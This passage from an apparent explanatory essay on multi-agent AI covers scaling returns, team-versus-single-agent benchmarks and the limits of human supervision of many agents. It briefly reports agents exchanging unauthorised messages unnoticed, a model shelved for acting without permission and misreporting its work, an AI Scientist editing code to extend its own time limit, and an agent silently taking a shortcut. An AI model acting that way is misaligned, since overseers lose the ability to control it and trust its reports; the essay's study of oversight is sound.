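Naam acknowledges most of this. He calls the experiments imperfect, wishes for more data and expects to revise his conclusion. He also makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic to test his view. Tests of larger groups than those behind the present curves would be the most informative. If scores on hard, unsaturated problems rose as much between 100 and 1,000 agents as between 10 and 100, the gains would not yet be levelling off. If they rose by more, even the logarithmic curve would underestimate the gains.

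### One agent thinking for longer

A user can apply more computing power to a problem by running a group of agents or by letting a single agent think for longer. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares the two using λ, which economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter. In a post quoted by Understanding AI, Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as economists' estimates for human teams.

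If N agents make progress N^λ times as fast as one, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7, then 100 agents work about 10 to 25 times as fast. A job that takes one agent 100 hours would take them four to ten hours. That uses 400 to 1,000 agent-hours, so the user pays four to ten times as much to get the answer sooner.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much speed the Navier–Stokes group gained. Its 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, they would have progressed 100 to 630 times as fast as one agent, which would have needed between one and six years for the same work. Ord's estimate is for a different model, so this only illustrates the long wait that Brown wanted to avoid.

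It is less certain that one agent could work productively for years, because its context window would fill up many times. Ord discusses this problem in online comments. The usual measurements of longer thinking stop well before the context limit, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that limit, the software has to compact the history by replacing it with a summary. Ord guesses that the benefit of further thinking would then grow more slowly, and that a group of agents might become competitive with a single one.

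But a group has a similar problem. Ten agents that have each written 900,000 tokens of reasoning cannot read all of one another's work, so they must rely on summaries. Ord suspects that reading a colleague's summary may not be very different from continuing from one's own. He also says that existing measurements of groups already reflect the drawbacks of summaries, while those of single agents do not yet reflect the drawbacks of compaction. That would make present comparisons somewhat unfair to groups on very long tasks. Ord thinks the effect may be real but finds it hard to describe precisely, and his comments are informal and not based on an experiment.

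Ord's estimate is less discouraging for groups than Naam's curves, because a power law with λ of 0.5 to 0.7 never levels off. If AI groups resemble human teams in this respect, the historical argument for an intelligence explosion still holds. Both can be right if Ord's figure describes how much sooner a group finishes and Naam's curves describe how much harder a problem it can solve.

### Folding a team into one agent

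Other sceptics question whether a team's members need to be separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to convert a team into one agent with a library of skills, one for each member's job. For the financial report, the extracting, analysing and writing agents would become three skills. The single agent would choose the right skill at each stage and keep the footnotes in its context window throughout. Such agents performed almost as well as the original teams, with far fewer tokens and less delay.

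The result is strong evidence against teams whose members are one model under different job titles. It is limited, however, because an agent chooses the right skill reliably only up to a certain library size, after which its accuracy drops sharply. The main cause is similarity between skills rather than their number alone. An agent will rarely confuse "extract figures" with "write summary", but it may well confuse five slightly different ways of extracting figures. Having the agent pick a category first and then a skill within it reduces the problem.

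The conversion loses the time a team saves by working in parallel, and the material must still fit into one context window. A library of skills also cannot reproduce a team built from different models, because every skill runs on the same model.

### Collective stupidity

The network scientist Petter Holme objects to the comparison with human society on which much of the optimistic case depends. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to the essay by Evans and colleagues, Holme points out that groups can also become more stupid. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now roughly cancel out. If so, a surplus of collective intelligence brought humanity to its present knowledge, AI learned from it, and neither people nor agents will get much further. Holme cites the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective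 intelligence does not scale well.

Holme claims only that nobody yet knows which story is true. The example from science is weaker than it looks, since each discovery can become more expensive while the field still knows far more than any member. But the main point stands. Human groups also fail, so their successes cannot show that groups of agents will succeed.

Holme then gives up the analogy, including his own use of it, because commercial pressure may soon make AI systems develop in ways that no longer resemble people. This also counts against sceptical arguments that rely on the diminishing returns of human teams. If human society is a poor guide to agents, researchers have to measure λ for agents directly, as Ord tries to do.

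### Trained teams and better models

Much of the evidence for low returns may soon be out of date, because developers only recently began training agents to cooperate. Training should reduce duplicated work, badly divided tasks and unhelpful messages, all of which lower λ. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to design groups of agents carefully, much as they build companies. He withdrew that view in October 2026 in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, where he concluded that AI can learn to organise work as it has learned other things. His evidence is mostly his own experience with the tools, and it concerns who designs the group, not how hard a problem the group can solve.

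Other premises of this view do not depend on training. Better teamwork will not shorten the wait for an experiment when the next step depends on its result, or give copies of one model knowledge that the model lacks. Naam allows for both possibilities when he says that progress needs breakthroughs in how agents divide up problems, and that the obstacle may lie in the structure of machine-learning problems themselves.

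Speed can also lead to greater ability over time. A group that runs experiments on how to improve AI may make the next model more capable, even though the group itself does not become more capable. According to Understanding AI, Brown does not expect groups to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he does not rule out three times faster.

AI research has sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarises a November 2026 report by the evaluation organisation METR on progress inside Anthropic. According to this summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution and saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent more, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the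 public version. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had said in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, responds that increased spending appears to explain much of the acceleration, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. He also argues that benchmarks overstate what individual agents can do. On real work inside AI companies, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam had estimated that the feedback loop of AI self-improvement was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, though he conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next.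 The METR result is a serious problem for his broader doubts about self-improvement, but less of one for his claim about groups, because the result combines the effects of better models, more agents and more money.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's essays on the blog Noahpinion, doubts that the dispute over groups matters much while models are improving so quickly. Naam's curves describe copies of a fixed model. A better model starts a new curve from a higher point, and a single copy of it may solve problems that no number of copies of the older model could.

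## Two views on whether people can stay in charge of many agents

The person responsible for AI agents won't read any faster as the agents become more capable. Pessimists conclude that people will soon be in charge of large groups of agents in name only. Optimists answer that nobody has ever run a large organisation by reading everything its members produce, and that the methods organisations use to supervise people should work on agents too.

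### The argument from fixed attention

Suppose each agent produces w words an hour that somebody ought to check, and a supervisor can read r words an hour carefully enough to notice a mistake. With N agents, the share of the work that the supervisor can check is at most

r / (N × w).

Doubling either the number of agents or their speed halves this share. A supervisor may learn to read somewhat faster, but N and w can grow a thousandfold.

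Checking even a small job takes a lot of reading. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of one orchestrator and four specialised agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them and could get through 16 such questions in an eight-hour day. In the Navier–Stokes run, according to One Useful Thing, the agents sent about 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or more than eight a second. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about two working years.

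If an organisation still requires a person to approve the work, that person can either delay the agents so much that their speed is no longer useful or approve the work without reading it. Passi and Singh think the market favours the second, because customers pay for agents that finish a job without interrupting them. Approval then becomes a formality, but the approver's name is still on the decision. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this person, who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Better agents may even make the problem worse, because people stay alert when one result in ten is wrong but find it hard to keep looking for an error that turns up once in a thousand.

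### Wrong methods behind right answers

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to work out each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average over all the flies. Its figures fell within the accepted range, so someone checking only the output would have accepted them. When the team examined the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer that looked just as tidy.

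Another task was to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher could check this work with a plot of the left and right legs' positions. The legs alternate as a fly walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read but misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements.

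The plot partly answers the argument from fixed attention. An expert who knows where to look can check a lot of work without reading most of it, so the share of words read exaggerates the problem. But this only helps with failures the expert has thought of. The fieldwork comes from one laboratory and doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that supervision can fail even with a single agent.

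Passi and Singh do not think oversight is hopeless, but they say a supervisor needs to know what an agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control its permissions, and have a chance to intervene in time. Developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation users need to decide when to use them. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanations are often wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Passi and Singh would prefer that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and that employers give supervisors the time, training and authority to stop a job.

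### The military case

An army may not be able to wait for a person to check an agent's work, as a laboratory usually can. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American command staffs follow a 200-year-old model and are too slow for a war in which agents act within milliseconds. It recommends smaller staffs supported by AI, which would mean fewer people per agent. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how this could leave commanders responsible for decisions that somebody else, or nobody, made, because the system works at machine speed and they review at human speed. An enemy can also plan to exploit this kind of supervision.

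A November 2026 essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks adds that no single person may be able to understand what happened. People remain formally responsible, but the practical ability to intervene is split among operators, AI companies, cloud providers and public authorities. The essay's main evidence is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged unauthorised messages. The messages were visible inside the company from May, but nobody properly understood them until a security alert in July. This happened in a company's tests, so it is indirect evidence about armies. It also has little to do with speed, since OpenAI had about two months. The harder problem was recognising what the messages meant, which slowing the agents down would not necessarily have solved.

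### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The pessimistic argument has a precise relative in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), W. Ross Ashby used the word "variety" for the number of different states that something can be in. Imagine a regulator that has to deal with D possible disturbances and has R possible responses. The disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. Assume that if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. With D disturbances and only R responses, some response has to serve for at least D/R disturbances, and each of those ends differently. So there are at least D/R different outcomes. Measured in bits (logarithms to base 2), this is the law of requisite variety:

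variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Ashby's simplest example is a press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and brightness. To get twenty equally good negatives, the photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Likewise, if a group of agents can get into 64 situations that each need a different correction, a supervisor with eight possible instructions will get at least eight different outcomes instead of the one wanted.

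The regulator's channels of communication matter as much as its responses. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general gets news of the enemy from ten signallers, who can together transmit 576,000 bits a day, and can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day. Even with perfect intelligence, the general could not counter an enemy whose movements varied by more than the orders could. Ashby also applied the law to dictators, arguing that Hitler's control over Germany, often described as total, amounted to "1 man-power". He left that claim for the future to test.

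A supervisor who sees only summaries receives limited information. Suppose that the 64 situations produce only four different summaries. The supervisor can then react in at most four ways, even with 64 instructions to choose from, and at least 16 different outcomes remain. If the summary of the financial report reads "all sources agree" both when all the sources agree and when an agent has dropped one that disagreed, the supervisor will treat the two cases alike, however skilled or diligent they are.

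But a supervisor can satisfy the law without seeing everything. If the 64 situations fall into four groups, and one correction works for every situation in a group, four summaries are enough. The law also sets no maximum number of agents. Ashby stressed that the difficulty comes from the variety of disturbances and that size is often a distraction. A thousand agents that go wrong in the same three ways may be easier to correct than ten that each go wrong differently.

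The law also allows for delegation. Twenty men may be unable to keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but perhaps they can maintain 2,000 air conditioners. Ashby gave figures for a similar case, a water bath whose temperature must be raised or lowered 100 times a day, which amounts to 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If choosing and building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner gains a factor of about 36 over the year, with the extra capacity coming from the thermostat.

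Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is a limited tautology, and that designers who take it for an empirical truth may overlook good ways of controlling something. Ashby had already accepted that the law does not depend on experiment. It follows from counting and applies only where its assumptions hold. Its practical use for a supervisor is to direct attention to which differences a summary preserves. Ashby also assumed that the owner knows what outcome is wanted. Anyone can check a thermostat with a thermometer, but a supervisor has no equally simple way to check whether a group's analysis of a company's prospects is sound.

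### How organisations manage without reading everything

Optimists see the air conditioners as typical. Google's chief executive inspects the work of very few of the company's 200,000 or so employees, and armies and governments are larger still. The leaders of these organizations set aims, delegate the work, forbid certain things, audit some of the results, and reward or punish. On this view, supervising agents is a similar problem, although agents are a new kind of subordinate.

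An August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, by a former commander of airmen at Fort Meade, argues that the US Department of Defense should command AI agents as subordinates instead of treating them as tools. Officers tell subordinates their intent, meaning what they want to achieve, and leave much of the method open. The officer concludes from experiments at home that agents can receive intent too. A national security memorandum of June 2026 had already ordered new rules to make autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". The essay draws on one person's experience, and an agent that usually carries out an intent may still misread it when it matters.

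Rules need little attention per agent. If no agent has the password to the company's bank account, the supervisor needn't watch for payments, whether there are ten agents or ten thousand. Audits scale well too. Suppose 2% of a group's results are faulty and an auditor checks 150 of them at random. The chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%, and is practically the same for a batch of 10,000 results as for ten million. The supervisor can therefore get a good estimate of the error rate even when people read almost none of the work.

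This reply to the argument from fixed attention is strong only for errors that are fairly common and tolerable one at a time. If one action in a million would ruin the company, a sample of 150 will almost certainly miss it. The auditor also has to recognise a fault when they see it, and an audit of only the final figures would have missed the single fly that stood in for the group.

The comparison with firms has a deeper weakness. A chief executive with 200,000 employees relies on their attention too, since most of them also read, notice things and sometimes object. Ashby's dictator likewise had only one man-power of his own, and others did the rest of the controlling. If one person directs 200,000 agents, that person's attention is the only human attention in the organisation. The success of firms shows that people can delegate control to other people, but not whether agents can take those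 people's place.

Incentives that work on employees also work poorly on agents. An employee who conceals a mistake risks their career and perhaps prison, whereas an agent has no career to lose, though developers can penalise concealment in training. Ethan Mollick points out in One Useful Thing that agents don't compete for promotion or protect their turf, so some of the reasons for monitoring employees don't apply to them. But managers also can't use pay or ambition to influence them.

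### Whether organisations will have time to adapt

Firms took a long time to develop audits and chains of command that work, and agents are spreading much faster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give some reason to expect that there will be time to do the same for agents in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

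Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss supervising groups of agents, but their view suggests that most organisations will not hand over work much faster than they learn to check it. That is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have regulators. It is less reassuring about individual companies, because some can adopt agents much faster than society does on average. One AI developer can start thousands of agents long before anyone has agreed on how to audit them.

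Kapoor and colleagues also describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading agents. If the gap persists, human attention will be needed most for open-ended work, where a program can't do the checking and agents are more likely to be wrong. In any case, Kapoor and colleagues would not rely on control alone. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand failures, to become central to managing AI risks, and consider it the most neglected defence currently.

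### When agents organise themselves

Mollick's change of mind about who designs groups of agents also matters for supervision. His earlier view, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), was that managing agents "is really a management problem", which would have kept people in charge by having them design the organisation. But when he later asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to brainstorm topics for an article, it started three agents without being told how to divide the work. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen agents. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI set the goals, split the agents into a few groups and changed their direction once, while Codex carried the best ideas between groups. The agents did nearly all the remaining organising.

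This makes supervision easier in one respect, because a person who no longer has to assign every job can spend that time checking results. But whoever designs a team also learns how it works. If Mollick had organised the thirteen agents himself, he would have known which agent checked the facts and where to look when a fact was wrong. When the agents organise themselves, their supervisor has to find this out afterwards, and the arrangement may have changed by then. A human designer can also build in safeguards, for example by preventing the agent that approves payments from having any contact with the agent that requests them.

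Mollick thinks the change is mostly good, provided people guide the agents in the right direction. He also sees a shift in what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the person who does the work may have different aims from the person who ordered it. This seems to cause little trouble among agents, but it can arise between the whole group and the people in charge. Mollick cites OpenAI's decision to shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in testing it acted without permission and misreported what it had done. Misreporting is especially damaging when a supervisor has delegated the organising, since the agents' reports may be the only information the supervisor has. Self-organisation relieves people of work they found tedious, but that work also kept them informed, so whether supervision improves depends on what replaces it as a source of knowledge.

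### Directing, understanding and stopping

Much of the argument over being "in charge" fails to distinguish three abilities: directing agents, understanding what they do and stopping them. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, asks whether control is meaningful if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in time, or approves a target without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. The person supervising the drones may understand what is happening and still be unable to stop it, while the person approving the target could say no but has no good basis for doing so.

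Directing agents means setting their goals and changing them. This takes little effort even for a very large group, because one message can redirect ten thousand agents, but it doesn't guarantee that they do the work properly. The biologists gave their agent the right goal, and it still replaced a group of flies with a single fly. More detailed instructions would prevent some of these errors, but Passi and Singh found the laboratory divided over how much detail to give. A short prompt left the agent to invent much of the method, while a very detailed one required the scientists to do the part of the work they wanted to delegate.

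Stopping also looks easy to scale, since one switch can halt every agent at once, but the switch has to be out of the agents' reach. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Stopping an agent also can't undo a payment that has gone through or a missile strike. Ashby distinguished regulators that react to a threat from those that react only once the damage has begun, like a thermostat that switches on after the water has cooled. Someone who reads an agent's records the next morning is the second kind of regulator. They can still fix a badly written paragraph, but they are too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

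The argument from fixed attention mainly threatens a supervisor's ability to understand the agents, because each different thing they do adds to what the supervisor must understand. Redirecting and halting the agents depend on that understanding. A supervisor who doesn't know what the agents are doing can still do both, but won't know when to. Optimists are right that heads of organisations understand only a fraction of what happens below them. But those leaders still need to understand enough to notice a problem while there is time to act, and how much that is depends on how bad the worst mistake could be.

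### Where the two views part

The formula for fixed attention doesn't give the number of agents a person can follow, so that number has to be measured. It will depend on the task and on whether the supervisor has checks as quick as the plot of the fly's legs. If a trained supervisor can follow hundreds of agents, the pessimistic argument applies only to very large groups, but if the limit is nearer five, it already applies to a lot of ordinary office work.

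Above that limit, other people or AI systems have to do the checking. Optimists expect the person at the top to keep control, as chief executives do. Pessimists expect some of the original intent to be lost at each layer. They also doubt that an AI overseer (an AI system that checks other agents' work and reports to people) will notice mistakes it would have made itself. Researchers can test this by planting errors at the bottom of a hierarchy and counting how many reach the person at the top.

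It is also unclear whether checking each agent in a group is enough to keep the group under control. The Modern War Institute warns that an autonomous system can cause serious harm through a series of steps that each look permissible. Passi and Singh add that groups can fail because one agent never asks another for information it needs. In the financial report, one agent might correctly extract the revenue in dollars and another the costs in euros, and a third might get the wrong result by subtracting one from the other without converting the currencies.

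## Does a team beat one agent on the same computing budget?

Anthropic's Claude Research beat a single agent by 90.2% in 2025, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens, and extra computing alone can produce a gain that large. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a test, its chance of solving a problem at least once in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. A verifier that picks out the successful attempt would therefore more than double the score, with no communication between agents. Research questions rarely come with a verifier, so Anthropic's single agent would probably have gained less from extra attempts, though it might also have gained from searching for longer. A fair test has to give the single agent the same computing budget as the team and a sensible way to use it.

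Whether two budgets are equal depends partly on the choice of measure, such as tokens, money, agent-hours or elapsed time. Ten agents running a cheap model can use far more tokens than one agent running an expensive model and still cost less. Ten agents can also finish ten agent-hours of work in one hour, while a single agent would take ten.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues released their comparison in December 2025 and have since revised it. The latest version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked alone and in independent, centralised, peer-to-peer and hybrid teams. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most teams had three workers, and every arrangement had the same tools. The table shows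 the best and worst reported team results for each benchmark, relative to a single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (peer-to-peer) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (peer-to-peer) | −11% (independent) |
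| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, and −70.0% means it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change was −0.3%, because large gains on some tasks cancelled large losses on others.

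The Minecraft tasks show where the losses came from. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. An orchestrator given the same job assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every worker could already see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything necessary. The rest of the team's effort went into messages. The financial questions, however, divided naturally by subject.

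Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per task on average, but the detailed settings suggest a looser match. A single agent could take ten steps, while three workers under an orchestrator could take up to 45 between them. Teams that exchanged messages averaged 26 to 44 turns per task, against about seven for the single agent. Turns can be short, so the token totals may still have been equal. If they weren't, the teams had the larger budget, which makes their losses stronger evidence against teams and their gain on financial tasks slightly weaker evidence for them.

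### A threshold at about 45%

The study also looks for a rule that predicts when teams help. In its statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. If a single agent does better than that, the model predicts that more agents will make things worse. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, and the team still has to pay for coordination.

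This threshold is uncertain. The 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The second term, which makes the benefit fall as P rises, is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The coefficient for the single agent's success rate alone passes this stricter test, but it shows only that every arrangement does better on easier tasks. Kim and colleagues nonetheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding. Some results in the table also don't fit the threshold. Peer-to-peer teams gained on office work, where the single agent's success rate was well above 45%, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks, where it was well below.

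Even so, the general pattern held for three newer models on the web tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36% to 50%. Models that did worse alone gained more from teams, and all three reached about the same success rate in their best teams.

The full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. The full model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations from the original benchmarks. But for the three newer AI models, it wrongly predicted in every case that the hybrid arrangement would be best. Someone deciding whether to use a team would do better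 to try both options on a sample of their own tasks than to rely on this model.

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in teams whose orchestrator checked the work. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Across all benchmarks, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2.

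Independent teams did badly in this study because nothing compared their members' results. A verifier can solve this problem by picking out the best result.

### One hundred agents, ten teams or one team

When a verifier is available, a team therefore has to beat best-of-N, which means keeping the best of N independent attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using 12 long tasks such as speeding up code for graphics processors and working out where groundwater pollution came from. Every agent ran the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours. The researchers split a budget of 100 agents into 100 separate agents, into ten teams of ten and, for four of the tasks, put all 100 on a single team.

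The teams had no manager or fixed roles. Members shared a forum where they could post a note or a whole solution file, and the software added the author's best score so far to every post. Reading and posting were optional. Agents labelled their reports with tags such as WIN and FAIL, and copied what worked. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes.

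Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten smaller teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. The average gain over separate agents was 27%, but more than half of that came from one task. Across the other 11, the gain averaged about 12%.

The exceptional task was in formal mathematics. Agents had to fill gaps in a proof written for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and their score was the percentage of gaps they closed. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Because there were only ten or eleven team runs per task, the 54.8 may largely reflect one team's luck. The average is a safer guide. The average team scored 23.2, still more than the best of the 100 separate agents, which together had ten times one team's budget. On one of the graphics-processor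 tasks, eight of the ten teams each beat the best of 100 separate agents.

This is good evidence that extra agents can add more than speed. The best score among the separate agents had nearly stopped rising by 50 agents, so another hundred would have added little. Sharing discoveries let the teams score higher than that.

### The mathematics of keeping the best

It may seem odd that ten teams can beat 100 agents, since 100 agents give the verifier ten times as many results to choose from. Wang and colleagues explain it with a simple model. Let an "entry" be whatever the verifier chooses between, either an agent or a team, and assume that the scores of entries follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The expected best of N independent entries is

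μ + σ × a(N),

where a(N) is the expected largest of N values of Z.

To approximate a(N), find the level u that only one value in N exceeds. For large u, the chance that Z exceeds u is about e^(−u²/2) / (u√(2π)). Setting this equal to 1/N and taking logarithms gives

u²/2 + ln u + ½ ln(2π) = ln N.

As N grows, the first term on the left outweighs the other two, so u is roughly √(2 ln N). A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of k agents each. Substituting B/k for N gives

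expected best ≈ μ(k) + σ(k) × √(2 ln(B/k)).

The mean and standard deviation now depend on k because a team of ten has different typical results from an agent working alone. An increase in the mean raises the expected best result by the same amount, but the benefit of choosing among entries grows slowly with the number of entries. Going from 10 entries to 100 raises the square root only from 2.15 to 3.03. If one team uses the whole budget, B/k is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the team gets no benefit from choosing and can win only through a higher mean.

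The square-root formula overstates the benefit for so few entries. The exact values of a(N) are 1.539 for 10 entries and 2.508 for 100. The table uses these values for a task in which agents trained a program to classify the nodes of a network.

| | 100 separate agents | Ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of one entry | 52.1 | 79.0 |
| Standard deviation | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| a(N) | 2.508 | 1.539 |
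| Benefit of choosing the best | 29.6 | 13.1 |
| Predicted best score | 81.7 | 92.1 |
| Measured best score | 81.5 | 95.1 |

Picking the best result raises the score of separate agents by 16.5 points more than that of teams, but the teams start 26.9 points ahead. If the scores of agents and teams varied equally, a team of ten would need a mean advantage of about 0.97 standard deviations to be worthwhile at a budget of 100 agents, but only 0.73 at a budget of 1,000. Teams should therefore become more attractive as budgets grow.

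Teams had a higher mean score than single agents on all 12 tasks, by 0.5 to 4.4 standard deviations of the agents' scores. The model predicted the winner correctly on nine tasks and failed where scores were far from normally distributed. For example, some agents did very badly on a task about placing advertisements on a grid. Their low scores increased the standard deviation, so the model wrongly predicted that other agents would do extremely well.

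### Large teams, managers and longer runs

Making one team larger helped at first, but the average score fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. On a geophysics task, the team of 100 scored 27.5, below both the ten small teams (34.6) and the best of 100 separate agents (33.1). Wang and colleagues suggest that members of large teams copy each other until they all settle on one solution.

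The evidence for the decline comes from very few runs, usually two for each of the larger sizes. The forum may also have been partly responsible. Teams of ten could see the whole list of posts, while large teams saw only the newest 100 titles and whatever they had not yet read. A better forum might move the peak. The results still complicate Naam's extrapolation to a billion agents, because a single team's score stopped rising while groups of small teams, with the same number of agents, kept improving.

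Teams did worse with a manager. In one version, an orchestrator assigned all the work and collected the reports, and workers could not contact each other. The orchestrator became a bottleneck, and on the three tasks with usable results, these teams scored below both the leaderless teams and the separate agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average leaderless team scored 76.5.

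A single agent could also use a larger budget by working for longer, the alternative Ord considers. On the node task, this raised the average score only slightly, from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working as a team for six hours, which uses as much computing as one agent working for twelve, averaged 57.4. But the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6 after six hours, so for a team of two the benefit came from having a second attempt, not from sharing. All the agents had been told they had twelve hours, and might have paced themselves differently if told they had six.

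Most of these results come from a small model, and a stronger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained less from teams. Its teams led on three of eight tasks, tied on three and trailed on two, including formal mathematics, where separate agents were ahead by about a point. A model that can do a task well alone gains less from working in a team, as Kim and colleagues' threshold would suggest, whatever its exact value.

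Users can also spend their budget on a better model instead of more copies. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen teams that cost as much as five Sol agents won on four of eight tasks, so the two options were about even at equal cost. On the mathematics task, the Qwen teams scored 52.0 against 47.9 for Sol.

### What a coding team costs

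Many practical tasks call for one finished product rather than several versions. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 200 such tasks at the AI company Cohere. In each task, agents received a working program and its documentation. They could run the program but not read its code, and they had to write a new program that behaved the same way. Hidden tests scored the result. An orchestrator could hand work to up to five workers.

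The study reports what each arrangement cost and how much each extra dollar improved the results, but it does not hold budgets equal. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol when the orchestrator waits for its workers to finish.

| Arrangement | Score out of 100 | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| One agent, detailed instructions | 57.7 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
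| Team, brief instructions | 61.8 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Team, workers available at every stage | 63.1 | $2.29 | 9.5 |
| Team, workers only for planning | 63.4 | $1.12 | 4.7 |
| Team, workers only for planning and on a cheap model | 60.1 | $0.40 | 3.7 |

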